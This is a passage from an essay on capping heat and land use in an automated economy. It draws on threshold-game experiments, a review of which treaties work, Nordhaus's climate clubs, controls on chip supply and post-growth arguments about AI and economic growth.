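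The players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that failure was especially common when players did not know how likely each threshold was. Governments facing a new industrial process would often not know this either.

Better information can come too late to change behaviour. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game played by 40 groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups contributed that much, compared with 30% when it could be anything up to $240. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 raised the share reaching $120 to 70%, though with only ten groups in each version this could be chance. A warning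 that narrowed it to between $84 and $156 raised the share to just 40%.

A known threshold also helps less when avoiding the loss requires a large sacrifice. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report on 750 people who played a game in groups of five. When groups had to give up half of their money to reach a known threshold, all of them reached it. When they had to give up three-quarters, only 64% did, and this fell to 28% when the threshold was uncertain. Groups that started with a lower target and learned halfway through that the threshold was higher did little better, at 28% to 36%. A cap that required countries to forgo most of their possible growth would resemble the game that required three-quarters.

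These were small games between equals, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often governments would cooperate, but the games are a better guide to the incentives governments would face. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the danger point for the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a wide range by the standards of these experiments. Legislators can write an exact number into a heat cap. However, the players lost their money automatically, whereas nothing happens to a country when the world passes 255 terawatts. To have the same effect, the cap would need a penalty that reliably followed any breach.

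Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples of treaties that changed countries' incentives. The ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members, and a treaty on oil pollution set technical standards for tankers. Such standards can become more worthwhile as more countries adopt them. A similar standard could require a tamper-resistant energy meter in every large industrial machine. If the main markets refused machines without one, manufacturers elsewhere would have a reason to fit them too.

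### Which treaties achieve their aims

Most treaties have not produced their intended results, according to a 2022 review that Poirier and Hoffman summarize in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. One of the reviewers explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. For treaties on other subjects, including the environment, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve results.

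This is encouraging but doesn't prove that enforcement works. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. An average over many treaties is also a poor guide to an unusual one, such as the ozone treaty, which succeeded in a field where most have not. But the success of trade treaties makes sense, because a country that breaks one can lose access to markets it values. A cap on heat or land offers each country no such private benefit, so its designers would have to add one.

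### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a club of countries that would charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff can benefit those countries by lowering the price they pay for imports. Members would therefore have a reason to impose it.

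Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, each of which joins only if it gains by doing so. With no tariff, none joins. A tariff of about 5% is almost enough to achieve a worldwide price of $50 a tonne, which would cut emissions by 36%. A price of $100 would cut them by 72%, but even a 10% tariff does not get everyone to join at that price. At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average price than aiming for $50, because most countries prefer to pay the tariff. With so few members, the tariff covers little of the world's trade.

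In one example, the other rich countries have agreed on a price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club, but a 4% tariff makes it $44.1 billion a year better off inside. These results assume that countries outside the club do not retaliate, and Nordhaus warns of serious dangers to the world trading system.

*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club whose members commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions. Developing countries with low emissions could join with a later deadline of 2055, and might face lower tariffs if they stayed out. The largest emitters would get no such concessions.

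Tariffs of this size would hardly restrain an automated economy. In Nordhaus's example, the 4% tariff itself costs the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stays outside, or about 0.1% of its income. An economy that doubled every year would grow by that much in half a day, and would need only eight weeks to make up the loss of a tenth of its output. It might also need little trade. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base of their own.

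A club could do more by controlling the supplies that growth depends on. If members sold advanced chips and machine tools only to countries that accepted the cap and its inspectors, a country outside the club would grow more slowly instead of paying a small yearly penalty. If this lengthened its doubling time from one year to three, a country with 1% of the members' combined industry would need 20 years to catch up instead of less than seven. The club would have to form before many countries could make these products themselves.

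### Whether a growing economy can keep to a cap

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will probably pursue growth too, at the expense of people and the environment. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to aim for everyone's wellbeing within planetary boundaries instead of a higher GDP. In their view, more efficient machines would not be enough, because companies tend to use the savings to produce more. They therefore recommend caps on resource use, alongside job guarantees, limits on wealth and public or non-profit ownership of AI companies.

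Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubts that caps would be enough without such wider changes. Pueyo imagines an economy in which superintelligent machines faithfully serve their companies and governments hardly interfere. Companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the rest, where

earnings kept = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

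Competition favours companies that pay less to workers, owners and governments. Eventually even the owners receive nothing, and companies produce mainly for one another, as in Critch's production web. Pueyo argues that setting a few minimum rules and leaving the rest to competition "does not suffice", because the companies will keep evolving in harmful directions. Governments would also have to change which companies succeed, for example by having public and private buyers favour those with good social and environmental records.

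This thought experiment cannot show that political limits would fail, because it assumes there are none. Pueyo gives separate reasons to doubt them. One, that nobody knows how to write rules for software, hardly applies to heat or land, which inspectors can measure. A more serious one is that governments and the public would come to depend on automated companies and lose the power to restrain them. A cap would be most vulnerable when industry first reached it, because companies would have built factories and borrowed money expecting further doubling.

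Supporters of growth can reply that it pays for environmental protection and relieves poverty. Brazil's forest enforcement and satellite monitoring cost less than $7 billion over a decade, and a richer country could spend many times that. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so. An economy held at its present size could not come close to that, even if it shared its output more equally.

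Reducing poverty is a much stronger reason for growth up to a cap than for growth beyond it. A heat cap of 255 terawatts would leave room for the tenfold rise in output that Binder thinks a rich world would need. Growth beyond the cap would reduce poverty less than a fairer distribution would, and the extra heat would harm everyone. Companies could still increase output under the cap by producing more with each watt.

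A country that adopted post-growth policies on its own would also face the problem Binder describes, because its neighbours' economies could keep doubling. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that governments could develop AI together in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Setting that up would require about as much trust between rival governments as agreeing on a cap.
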